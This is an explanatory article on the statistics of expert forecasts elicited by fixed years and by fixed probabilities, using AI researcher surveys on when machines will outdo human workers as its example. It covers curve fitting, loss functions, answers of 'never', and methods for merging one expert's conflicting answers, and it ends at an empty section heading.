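# Asking for a forecast by year and by probability, and combining the answers into one distribution per expert

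## Two ways to ask when something will happen

There are two ways to ask when an uncertain event will happen. One can give a year and ask how likely the event is by then, or give a probability and ask for the year by which the event becomes that likely. Surveys of AI researchers use both kinds of question to find out when researchers expect machines to outdo human workers. The two kinds should produce the same forecast, but in practice they don't. The best-known published dates combine answers to both.

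Both questions concern the same underlying belief. Take a bridge under construction. An engineer on the project does not know when it will open, but she has some view about every date: very unlikely within a year, even odds within four years, close to certain within fifteen. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a rising curve, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. For every year, it gives the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, since a bridge that is open by 2030 also counts as open by 2031. A few points on the engineer's curve might look like this:

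| Years from now | Probability that the bridge has opened |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% |

A fixed-years question supplies the left-hand column, as in "How likely is the bridge to open within four years?" The engineer finds four years on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve and reads off 50%. A fixed-probabilities question supplies the right-hand column, as in "Within how many years is the bridge 50% likely to open?" She starts from 50% on the vertical axis, goes across to the curve and drops down to four years. Let T be the time until the opening and F(t) the probability that T is at most t. The fixed-years question asks for F(t) at a chosen t. The fixed-probabilities question asks for the inverse, the earliest t at which F(t) reaches a chosen p.

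A coherent forecaster's answers to the two questions must match, because both come from the same curve. Suppose the engineer gives the bridge a 50% chance of opening within four years, and later says that the chance first reaches 50% after six years. She may have good reasons for either answer, but they contradict each other, because the second implies that the chance at four years is still below 50%.

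Matching answers can still look different. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two kinds of question logically equivalent, except that a survey with few questions will sample different points of the curve. A survey with three questions about the bridge might ask for the years at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the engineer would answer two, four and eight. Or it might ask for the probabilities at two, five and ten years. Only the two-year point appears in both sets. The other answers constrain each other loosely, so a small inconsistency can go unnoticed. For example, someone who gives 50% at four years and 90% at eight can give any probability from 50% up to just under 90% for year five without contradicting herself.

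### The two AI milestones

The largest surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 round, the subject of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was smaller.

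Two milestones recur in these surveys. The questionnaire for the second round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, working without help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when people could build machines that outdo human workers in every occupation, again on both quality and cost. Both definitions set aside work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

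That instruction is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But under the question's wording, an occupation counts as automatable even if no employer ever buys the machines to do it.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the 2023 forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 but for FAOL only in 2116. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire beyond the definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that scientific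 activity continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question comes at the end of a series about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher). The gap is a separate issue from the direction of the question, because each milestone has its own fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, so any comparison of the two directions has to hold the milestone constant.

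### From one direction to two

Before ESPAI, surveys of this sort usually fixed the probabilities and asked for years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI authors. Of the 549 people polled, 170 responded. The survey also used the term HLMI, but defined it less strictly, as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine, and the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For a later milestone, machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, Müller and Bostrom instead asked how likely it was within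 two years and within thirty years of HLMI. They never asked about the same milestone both ways, so their data cannot be used to tell whether the form of the question affected the answers. The 2016 ESPAI allowed that comparison by randomly assigning half of its respondents to each form.

A question that fixes the probability and asks for a year may have no answer if the event might never happen. If the city might cancel the bridge, the engineer's curve could level off at 85%, and then no year is the right answer to "by when is it 90% likely?". Müller and Bostrom provided a "never" box for such cases. Two respondents ticked it for the 10% question, seven for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. A person who ticks "never" only at 90% may still think HLMI quite probable. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the 2075 median describes only the respondents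 who thought the probability would reach 90% at some point.

Disbelief was also common in at least one older poll they reprint. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

ESPAI's forms have blanks for a number of years and no "never" box, but some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" anyway. For the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues replaced these entries with 100,000,000 years. Fixed-years questions avoid this problem because a sceptic can write a low probability for every date. But a 5% answer for fifty years from now could come from someone who expects the event in 200 years or from someone who expects it never to happen.

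### What a second direction adds

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says the questions were varied to reduce noise from unknown framing biases. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how the same question is asked. A survey that asks only for years, or only for probabilities, may have a large framing effect that researchers can't detect.

Half of the 2016 respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, except for HLMI, where the last interval was 40 years. The 40 was a typing error, which later rounds kept so that their results would stay comparable.

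If half of a group think the event will reach a 50% chance within 40 years, that half must also give it at least a 50% chance of happening within 40 years, so the group's median answer to the 40-year question should be about 50%. The medians of two similar groups, each asked one of the questions, should therefore match in the same way as one coherent person's answers. This doesn't hold for means, which a few very late dates can shift a lot. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away, but the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

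In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues averaged the answers from the two framings because they found no clear guidance on which was more accurate. They noted that earlier surveys of HLMI had fixed the probabilities, while psychologists studying forecasts had fixed the values. If one framing yields dates ten years too early and the other six years too late, the average is only two years too early. If both err the same way, the error of the average falls between the two. An analyst who doesn't know which framing to trust can average them as a hedge, but this removes the bias completely only when the two errors are equal and opposite.

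Asking both ways would also be useful if every respondent were perfectly coherent, because each format can miss information that the other captures. Questions with fixed dates may cover only a small part of the curve. For truck driving, the 2016 respondents gave median probabilities of 50%, 75% and 95% at 10, 20 and 50 years, which cover the upper half of the curve. For full automation of labor, the medians at the same dates were 0%, 0.01% and 3%, which leave nearly the whole rise of the curve unobserved. Questions with fixed probabilities cover the same range of the curve however soon or late the event is expected. The other half of the sample, who were asked this way, placed full automation at 50, 90 and 200 years. However, these questions do not directly give the probability at a date a policymaker might care about, such as ten years from now.

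### Same person or split sample

A survey that wants both directions can put both to each person or put one to each half of the sample.

Asking the same person both ways shows directly whether her answers agree. If they conflict, the conflict can't be due to differences between groups of experts. An analyst can also fit a single curve to all six of her answers, or show her the conflict and let her revise. But the form takes twice as long, and the second set of answers is not independent of the first. Someone who has just written "40 years" next to 50% may remember it when asked about 40 years and write 50% to be consistent. The framing effect would then look smaller than it is among people who see only one version.

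Randomly assigning each person one version of the question avoids that contamination. With large groups, a big gap between the two sets of answers must then come from the question. However, this method doesn't show how any individual would have answered the other version.

According to Grace and colleagues, the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI split people equally between the two directions and kept each person in one direction for the entire survey to minimise confusion. The printed 2022 questionnaire shows both HLMI questions on the same page, but each respondent received only one of them.

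AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines its "aggregate forecast" as a CDF that combines answers from both framings. Analysts first fit a complete curve, in ESPAI's case a gamma curve, to each respondent's three answers, and then average the curves across respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require a number of judgement calls. For HLMI in 2023, the combined curve merges 875 people who gave years with 837 other people who gave probabilities. If for some year the first group's curves average 60% and the second group's 40%, the combined curve stands at about 50%. Because no researcher answered both questions, that figure is a compromise between two groups and cannot show what one expert would conclude after answering both.

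## Fitting a curve to one expert's answers

An expert's three answers give only three points on her CDF. Those are sometimes enough, but Adamczewski gives two reasons to fill in the rest with a formula. First, "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey, so comparing the two requires probabilities for years that neither asked about. Second, an analyst cannot average one person's dates with another person's probabilities without first turning both sets of answers into curves. Adamczewski also notes that respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts drew from them, so the shape between the points is the analyst's assumption.

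### The gamma fit

Grace and colleagues set the usual procedure with the 2016 data. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, then applied it to their own surveys. Each respondent's answers become three pairs of a year and a probability. It makes no difference which half of the pair the question supplied. A program then looks for the gamma distribution whose CDF comes closest to the three points. That CDF is

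$$F(t; k, \theta) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\, du$$

where t is the number of years from now and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches the curve sideways, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape k mostly affects the early part. With k = 1, an event that has not happened yet is equally likely in every coming year, as in radioactive decay. With k above 1, the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs, which gives the CDF an S shape.

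"Closest" needs a loss function, a measure of misfit for the program to make as small as possible. The usual choice is least squares on the probabilities:

$$\text{minimise over } k \text{ and } \theta: \quad \sum_{i=1}^{3} \big(p_i - F(t_i; k, \theta)\big)^2$$

The program squares the gap between the stated probability and the curve at each stated year, then adds up the three squares. There is no formula for the best k and θ, so the program adjusts them step by step until the sum stops falling.

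The gaps between the curve and the expert's answers are measured in probability, even when the expert answered in years. Near the top of a CDF, where the curve is almost flat, a small gap in probability can correspond to a gap of decades.

### One expert, two sets of answers

Take an invented expert who answers about HLMI in both directions. (Her numbers are the median answers to the two versions of the question in the 2023 survey.) Asked for years, she puts a 10% chance at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. Asked for probabilities, she gives 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Least squares produces these two curves:

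| Question | Her answers | Best gamma | Curve at the same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% at 5, 20, 50 years | shape 1.59, scale 15.5 years | 9.5%, 50.4%, 89.5% |
| Fixed-years | 10%, 30%, 50% at 10, 20, 40 years | shape 1.28, scale 40 years | 12.7%, 27.0%, 51.1% |

The fixed-probabilities curve misses each answer by about half a percentage point, which is a smaller difference than anyone can judge by introspection. Rounder parameters fit nearly as well: a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years give 10.1%, 49.8% and 88.3%. The individual parameter values therefore mean little, because a higher shape and a lower scale largely cancel out.

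The fixed-years curve fits worse, missing her answers by up to three percentage points. Her probability rises by 20 points between years 10 and 20, then takes another 20 years to rise by the same amount. A gamma curve that rises fast enough in the second decade does not slow down enough afterwards, so the best-fitting curve is too high at her first and last answers and too low at the middle one.

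The curve from her dates reaches 50% after 20 years and 90% after 51, while the curve from her probabilities takes 39 and 112 years. At 40 years, they give 82% and 51%. A better fit would not close this gap, because her answers conflict. The 112-year figure is also somewhat doubtful because she said nothing about any year after the fortieth or any probability above 50%, so the upper half of that curve comes from the gamma formula alone.

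### How a fit can lose an answer

A curve with two parameters can generally meet two points, but it meets a third only by chance, as it does with the invented expert's dates. To see how well the gamma fits real answers, Adamczewski plotted nine fits from the worse half of the fixed-probabilities responses. The median fit was acceptable. Among roughly the worst 15%, the curve tended to pass almost exactly through two answers and far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

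In one case a respondent put a 90% chance on the event happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave about 99.986% for that date. The fit reduced the chance of the event taking longer from one in ten to about one in 7,000. It raised the odds of the event happening by then from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold change. The same change in odds would move a 50% probability above 99.8%. Another curve missed a respondent's 10% answer by a factor of 13 in odds, and about one fit in six ranked as poor as that or worse.

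The curve can fit the outer answers poorly because squared error puts a low limit on the penalty for some misses there. If the curve gives 100% where the expert said 90%, the squared error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, which is the most it can be when the curve is too high. The same limit applies if the curve gives 0% where she said 10%. At 50%, the squared error can reach 0.25. When no gamma curve fits all three answers, the total error is often smallest if the curve matches the median and one outer answer and misses the other, which adds at most 0.01.

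### Log loss

Adamczewski recommends a different loss function, log loss, also called cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \Big[p_i \ln F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\ln\big(1-F(t_i)\big)\Big]$$

Each term is smallest when the curve equals the stated probability. As the curve approaches 100% where the expert said 90%, ln(1 − F) falls towards minus infinity, so the term grows without limit and the program can no longer ignore that answer.

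The 150-year respondent shows how log loss differs from squared error. Moving from 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.56 to the log loss, while moving from 50% to 60% adds about 0.02. Either move adds about 0.01 to the squared error. For small misses, log loss behaves like squared error divided by p(1 − p), so a miss at 10% or 90% counts 2.8 times as much as an equal miss at 50%, and a miss at 1% counts about 25 times as much.

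Refitting the invented expert's fixed-years answers with log loss gives a shape of about 1.39 and a scale of about 36 years. The curve now gives 11.7%, 26.4% and 51.7%, which is closer to her 10% but further from her 30%. Some misfit remains because the gamma has only two parameters, but the misfit is now where it changes the odds less.

The theoretical case for log loss is less rigorous than the practical one. The usual justification treats each point as a separate yes-or-no forecast and measures how far the curve's forecast is from the expert's. But three points on one CDF aren't three separate events, and Adamczewski calls the argument an intuitive motivation. In the plotted examples, log loss removed the extreme cases and barely changed most other fits.

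### Curves that meet every answer

Another remedy is to drop the gamma and choose a curve that passes through all three points. The simplest is a set of straight lines. Between the expert's 50% at 20 years and her 90% at 50, a straight line gives 70% at 35 years. The statistician Rick Wicklin notes in the comments to his SAS tutorial, *Fitting a distribution to an expert's opinion*, that this works for any numbers. However, the yearly probability jumps at each stated point, and the curve ends at the last one. Adamczewski used smooth curves of his own design, which pass through any number of points and can have a lower bound, an upper bound or both. The algorithm is proprietary, but the curves he fitted to the survey are public.

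A published alternative is the metalog distribution, which Tom Keelin introduced in 2016. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review it alongside other curves that take an expert's stated points as their inputs. For a waiting time that cannot be negative, the three-term version gives the date t at which the probability reaches p:

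$$\ln t(p) = a_1 + a_2 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a_3\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Inserting three answers yields three linear equations for the three coefficients, with no search needed. The invented expert's dates give 2.996, 0.524 and −0.267.

The equations always have a solution, but the solution is not always a CDF. If an expert answers 5, 6 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%, the metalog through those points reaches 10% at 5 years and 20% at 4.6 years. This is impossible, because a CDF cannot reach a higher probability at an earlier date. An analyst has to check for this and, where it happens, use an approximate fit or another curve.

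Hadlock and Bickel (2017), in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, offer a family without this problem. It takes the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, or any other set placed symmetrically around the median, plus a lower bound and, if wanted, an upper one. The formula then follows directly from those inputs. For the invented expert, with a lower bound of today, it is

$$t(p) = 50\,\exp\Big\{1.204\,\sinh\big[\operatorname{arcsinh}(0.594\,z_p) - 0.702\big]\Big\}$$

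where z_p is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p (−1.28 for 10%, zero for 50%, 1.28 for 90%). At 1.28 the bracket is zero, so t is 50 years, and at zero the formula gives 20. The family also accepts the 5, 6 and 50 years that defeat the metalog. Analysts who switch to it do not have to give up the gamma's general look, either: a University of Texas poster, also titled *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, reports that the version with only a lower bound closely approximates gamma curves.

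An exact fit settles the curve at the stated points and nowhere else. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates this with an expert who gives only a median and quartiles. A normal curve, a t-distribution and a Cauchy curve all pass exactly through her answers, and their tails differ widely. The same happens with the invented expert. The table includes a shifted lognormal, an ordinary lognormal curve moved left or right along the time axis:

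| Curve | Year of 99%, from her fixed-probabilities answers | Year of 90%, from her fixed-years answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, least squares | 91 | 112 |
| Johnson | 85 | does not apply |
| Shifted lognormal | 96 | 309 |
| Metalog | 122 | 829 |

When the expert gives dates for set probabilities, her answers go up to 90%, so the fitted curves differ by a few decades at 99%. When she gives probabilities for set years, her answers stop at 50%, and the 90% date ranges from about one century to more than eight centuries away, depending on the curve. The gamma curve gives the earliest date but fits those answers worst, and its date reflects the curve's shape rather than any answer she gave above 50%.

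Asking the expert a fourth question would help more than using a better formula. Perepolkin and colleagues describe checking the chosen curve by asking for a date further out. If her answer is later than the curve implies, they suggest a curve with a heavier tail. The Johnson family with only a lower bound has lognormal tails. *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* adds a separate tail parameter, which the extra answer could set.

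*Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) argues that an expert's stated points are preliminary guesses, prone to errors of judgement, and that fitting such noisy data exactly makes little sense. This is persuasive for small misses. Someone who writes 5, 20 and 50 is rounding, and her 50% may as well be 50.4%. It doesn't justify the 777-fold change in odds, because nobody who says 90% means 99.98%. A smooth curve that misses by a point or two is harmless, so the important check is the size of each miss, preferably measured in odds.

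### Can three parameters be enough?

Adamczewski writes in a footnote that he knows of no three-parameter family that can match three arbitrary points of a CDF. He tried the three-parameter generalised gamma many times and concluded that it cannot do this, though he had no proof.

The remark is wrong for fixed-probabilities questions. ESPAI's probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% are symmetric around the median. With the lower bound set to today, a Johnson curve has three free inputs, and it passes through any three dates in rising order.

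Answers to fixed-years questions are harder to fit because the expert chooses the probabilities, which are rarely symmetric. For example, the invented expert gave 10%, 30% and 50%. Of the curves with an explicit formula that Perepolkin and colleagues review, only the metalog can be fitted to asymmetric probabilities, and it can fail in the way described above.

Even here, a three-parameter curve fits exactly if it doesn't have to start today. The shifted lognormal has the form t(p) = A + B·r^z, where z is again the normal value for p. For any three rising points with probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%, the ratio of the second gap in years to the first determines r. Every possible ratio corresponds to some positive r, and A and B then follow from two of the points. If r is exactly 1, an ordinary normal curve fits instead. For the expert's fixed-years answers, r is about 5.5, B about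 33.8 and A about 6.2.

The drawback is that the fit determines where the curve starts. Here it starts 6.2 years from now, which gives the event no chance of happening sooner, though she never said that. For her fixed-probabilities answers, the curve starts ten years in the past and gives a probability of about 2% that the event has already happened. When r is below 1, the curve also makes the event certain by some date. The shifted log-logistic curve in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), also set by three stated points, has a movable start too. Adamczewski's remark therefore holds only in the narrower sense that, for fixed-years answers, the reviewed families include no three-parameter curve that starts today and is sure to fit.

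In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience. Some respondents gave years for set probabilities, and others gave probabilities for set years. The team had planned to fit gamma distributions but dropped them because two parameters could not reproduce three answers. Instead they tried four curves in turn and kept the first that came within one year of every stated date. One of the curves was checked on probabilities instead, and had to come within one percentage point.

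The metalog worked for 812 respondents (66.4%). The Johnson curve, tried only on fixed-probabilities answers that the metalog had failed to fit, worked for another 18. A mixture of three skewed normal curves worked for 90 more, and a shifted lognormal for 194. No curve passed for the remaining 109 (8.9%). The mixture has twelve parameters but is fitted to only three answers, so many different versions fit equally well, and which one is chosen depends more on the software than on the respondent.

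### Answers of 0%, 100% and "never"

No smooth curve that starts today and rises forever can exactly fit an answer of 0% or 100% for a future date. In the 2023 ESPAI, more than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents gave a 100% chance that the work of retail salespeople would be automatable within 50 years. For full automation of labor within ten years, the median answer was 0%. A gamma CDF can get close to these answers but never match them, because it is above 0% at every future date and always below 100%. The metalog formula fails altogether for these answers because it takes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

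Most people who write 0% probably mean "too small to bother with". An analyst can treat 0% as anything below 0.5% and 100% as anything above 99.5%, and count a miss only when the curve falls outside that range. Log loss also penalizes small misses on these answers lightly. If the expert says 0% and the curve gives 1%, the loss is only 0.01. The loss becomes large when the curve is nearly certain and the expert is not.

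When an expert's three answers are all zero, however, there is no best-fitting gamma distribution. Any curve that stays low for fifty years fits the answers, and the fit keeps improving as the curve puts the event further away.

Very distant years also cause problems. In 2023, the median answer for a 10% chance of full automation was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any date beyond 5,000 years as "never" and left those answers out of their analysis. Of their 164 respondents, 15 gave such an answer for at least one scenario, and some confirmed in a comment box that they meant "never". Dreksler and colleagues excluded years of 9999 or later.

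Leaving out "never" answers removes sceptics from the sample, but replacing those answers with a huge number can be worse. A respondent might give 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. If "never" becomes 100,000,000 years, as in the 2023 ESPAI analysis, any gamma that fits the first two answers is practically at 100% by then. This gives a squared error of 0.01, and every alternative has a larger error. The best fit therefore matches the two real answers and reaches 90% after about 52 years, even though the respondent believes the probability will never get that high. Log loss makes this case worse, because the curve would have to keep a real chance of the event taking longer than 100 million years, which would ruin the fit to the two real answers.

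A better curve levels off. Let ν be the probability that the event never happens and G(t) an ordinary CDF, such as a gamma, for the date if it does happen. Then

$$F(t) = (1-\nu)\,G(t)$$

This curve rises towards 1 − ν and stays below it, like the engineer's curve for a bridge that might be cancelled. Zhang and colleagues point out that fitting a plain gamma means assuming that the probability eventually reaches 100%, and they advise caution about the far end. This assumption is probably part of why their group curves were so steep.

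Suppose the invented expert adds that there is a 20% chance of HLMI never arriving. Dividing her fixed-years answers by 0.8 gives her probabilities if it does arrive, which are 12.5%, 37.5% and 62.5%. Fitting a gamma distribution to these and multiplying it by 0.8 gives about 12%, 28% and 51% at 10, 20 and 40 years, slightly closer to her answers than the earlier fit. The curve still reaches 50% at about 39 years, but the probability of HLMI within a century falls from 87% to 76%. There is no longer a date for 90%, because the total probability of arrival is only 80%.

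Her three answers alone are not enough to determine that 20%. A ceiling of 60% fits them even better, but only because they happen to rise more slowly after year 20. The value of ν has to come from a separate question, which Dreksler and colleagues asked. The AI researchers' median probability that AI systems would never have subjective experience was 10%, and their mean was 29%. A minority evidently thought "never" quite likely, and a curve that rises to 100% would seriously misrepresent their views.

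### Small effect on the average, large effect on a person

The choice of curve has surprisingly little effect on the headline numbers. Adamczewski refitted the 2023 survey with his exact curves, with log loss, and with other standard distributions such as the Weibull, and the aggregate CDF hardly changed each time. He found that the errors of the gamma fits were biased in places. He says he does not fully understand why the average changes so little, but suggests that most individual fits were good enough.

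One badly fitted curve has little effect on the 2023 HLMI forecast, which averages the probabilities of 1,712 people at each year. If one person's curve is at 100% where she said 90%, the average rises by 0.006 percentage points. If 15% of all curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would rise by 1.5 points. The distortions from bad fits also matter little when probabilities are averaged, because changing a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes the average.

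None of this helps when a forecast comes from a single expert. If we want her probability that HLMI takes more than 150 years, the difference between one in ten and one in 7,000 matters, and there are no other respondents to dilute the error. The same problem arises when an analyst combines one expert's two sets of answers. If the fitted curve already misses her 90% date, the combined curve will miss it too, and the error will look like part of her opinion. Methods that average odds instead of probabilities are just as sensitive to bad fits, even in large groups. Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds to the survey because in almost every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve is enough to push the combined result to that extreme.

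## Merging the two directions into one distribution

The invented expert's two sets of answers contradict each other. An analyst who needs a single forecast from her can fit one curve to all six answers, average the probabilities of her two curves, average their years, or show her the conflict and let her resolve it. Her own revision has no formula. The three calculations give these results, in years from now:

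| Curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From her dates alone | 5 | 20 | 51 |
| From her probabilities alone | 8 | 39 | 112 |
| Joint fit to all six answers | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| Averaging probabilities | 6 | 27 | 84 |
| Averaging years | 7 | 29 | 81 |

The merged curves all reach 50% in a little under 30 years. They differ more at 90%, where the latest date is 11 years after the earliest. Each method makes a different assumption about why she contradicted herself.

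### Averaging probabilities

At year 40 her two curves stand at 82% and 51%, so their average is about 67%. Averaging them at every year gives the merged curve. This is the forecast of an analyst who thinks that one of the two curves is her real view but has no idea which, and so gives each a 50% chance. The merged curve therefore treats the conflict between the two as part of the uncertainty. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a paper on combining epidemic forecasts, describes the same premise, that each forecast captures a possible outcome and the differences between forecasts therefore belong in the result.

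For two curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4}$$

The second term is the variance added by the disagreement between the two curves. The expert's curves have means of about 25 and 52 years and standard deviations of about 20 and 45 years. The first term is roughly 1,230 and the second 180, which gives the merged distribution a standard deviation of 37 years. Only an eighth of the variance comes from the distance between the two means, because both curves were already very wide.

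The second term dominates when the curves are narrow. Howerton and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of case numbers, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of almost 13, wider than either forecast.

### Averaging years

Her curves reach 50% after 20 and 39 years, so averaging years puts the merged 50% date at 29. Doing this at every probability produces a curve that lies horizontally between the two originals. In the epidemic example, the result has a single peak at 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5, both halfway between the values in the two forecasts. Howerton and colleagues also give the premise for this method, which is that each forecast is a noisy sample from one underlying distribution, so the differences are like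 sampling error and should cancel.

This method keeps the typical shape of the curves. Two normal curves average to a normal curve, and two gamma curves with the same shape and scales of 10 and 30 years average to a gamma curve with that shape and a scale of 20 years. The expert's two gamma curves have shapes of 1.59 and 1.28, which are close enough that their average also looks much like a gamma curve.

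*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that averaging probabilities and averaging years give the same mean, and that averaging years always gives the lower variance. For the expert, the mean is 38 years, and the standard deviation is 37 years when averaging probabilities and a little under 33 when averaging years.

Cooke points out that, oddly, the width of the averaged curve does not depend on how far apart the originals are. Moving one of the expert's curves a century later without changing its width would move the merged curve fifty years later but make it no wider. The expert would therefore look equally sure whether her two answers differed slightly or contradicted each other wildly.

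Averaging years also fails when a curve levels off, because a fixed-years curve that never rises above 80% has no 90% date to average. Averaging probabilities still works, and the merged curve levels off at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of "never".

Evidence is mixed on whether averaging years or averaging probabilities gives better forecasts. Cooke compared the two methods on 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for a total of 580 quantities with known true values. He tested whether the true values fell inside the stated ranges about as often as they should. At the 5% level, averaged quantiles (the equivalent of averaged years) failed this test in 28 studies, and averaged probabilities failed it in two. Taylor and Meng (2023) reviewed other fields in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* and found that results varied. Averaging quantiles did better on economic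 surveys, studies of electricity prices had conflicting results, and the two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights.

These results all concern different experts or different models, but an expert who answers two versions of one question draws on the same knowledge both times, so her second answer adds less than a second expert's would. Averaging probabilities describes her beliefs better if she is torn between a short and a long timeline and each version brought out one of them. Averaging years is better if she has one view that each version distorted slightly. For curves as wide as hers, the choice between the two averages moves the 90% date by three years, although the two directions put that date 61 years apart.

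Taylor and Meng also offer a compromise, which averages the curves along a slanted line, between vertical (probabilities) and horizontal (years). Under certain assumptions, the width of the result also lies between those of the other two methods. They choose the angle that would have forecast best in the past. There are no past HLMI dates to check against, and the angle is hard to pick by intuition because its meaning depends on the units of the time axis. A 45-degree line is practically vertical if the axis counts years and much less steep if it counts centuries.

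### One curve through six answers

The joint fit is the single gamma distribution that comes closest to all six points, fitted directly rather than through two separate curves. Its shape is about 1.5 and its scale is about 23 years.

In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) compare the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances are slightly inconsistent with plane geometry. The surveyor adjusts them until they are consistent, and the adjusted figures are more precise than any single measurement. Lindley and colleagues likewise assume that a person has a coherent set of probabilities that the questioning distorts, and they estimate that set by least squares. In one of their examples, a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain on the first day, an 80% chance on the second day if the first is wet, and a 20% chance of rain on both.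 The first two answers imply a 32% chance of rain on both days, so at least one of the three answers must change.

The joint curve is far from the expert's answers. At 40 years it gives 67%, where she wrote 50%, and at 50 years it gives 77%, where she wrote 90%. The typical gap is 11 percentage points. The curve's standard deviation is still only 28 years, less than either average, because the method treats these gaps as noise and discards them. An expert whose six answers all lay exactly on this curve would get the same forecast.

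Least squares also implicitly gives the two kinds of answer different weights. It measures errors in probability, so a wrong date counts for less where the curve is flat. Writing 15 years instead of 5 would count as an error of 20 percentage points, while writing 60 years instead of 50 would count as only 7 or 8. The penalty for missing her 90% date is therefore small, and the joint curve misses it by more than two decades.

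An analyst could just as well measure all the misses in years, on a ratio scale, so that a miss of 10 years instead of 5 counts the same as 100 instead of 50. The best-fitting gamma then reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 8, 26 and 62 years. This moves the 90% date from 73 years to 62, although her answers are the same. The fit also depends on how many questions of each type she answers. If she had answered six fixed-years questions and three fixed-probabilities ones, the fit would lean towards her probabilities because there were more of them.

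A better joint fit would divide the gap between each answer and the fitted distribution by the error expected for that type of question. But estimating that error requires asking people the same question several times, and Lindley and colleagues explain that this rarely works because people remember their earlier answers.

### Letting the expert decide

A formula can't identify which answers an expert would withdraw on reflection, so an analyst can instead show her both curves. She may realise that she typed 50% for year 40 without thinking, or that "20 years" was the first round number that came to mind. She can then withdraw that answer and keep the rest.

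This method assumes that the expert has a considered view, which the conflict between her answers will bring out. If she doesn't, she may split the difference to end the conversation, and the analyst will record an average as her judgment. The display can also sway her. If she sees the curve from her dates first, she may treat it as the default and adjust the other curve towards it. An analyst who uses this method should keep the original answers, so that others can see how far she moved and in which direction.

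It isn't an option for ESPAI's data, because each respondent answered in only one direction.

### Why the answers cannot reveal the bias

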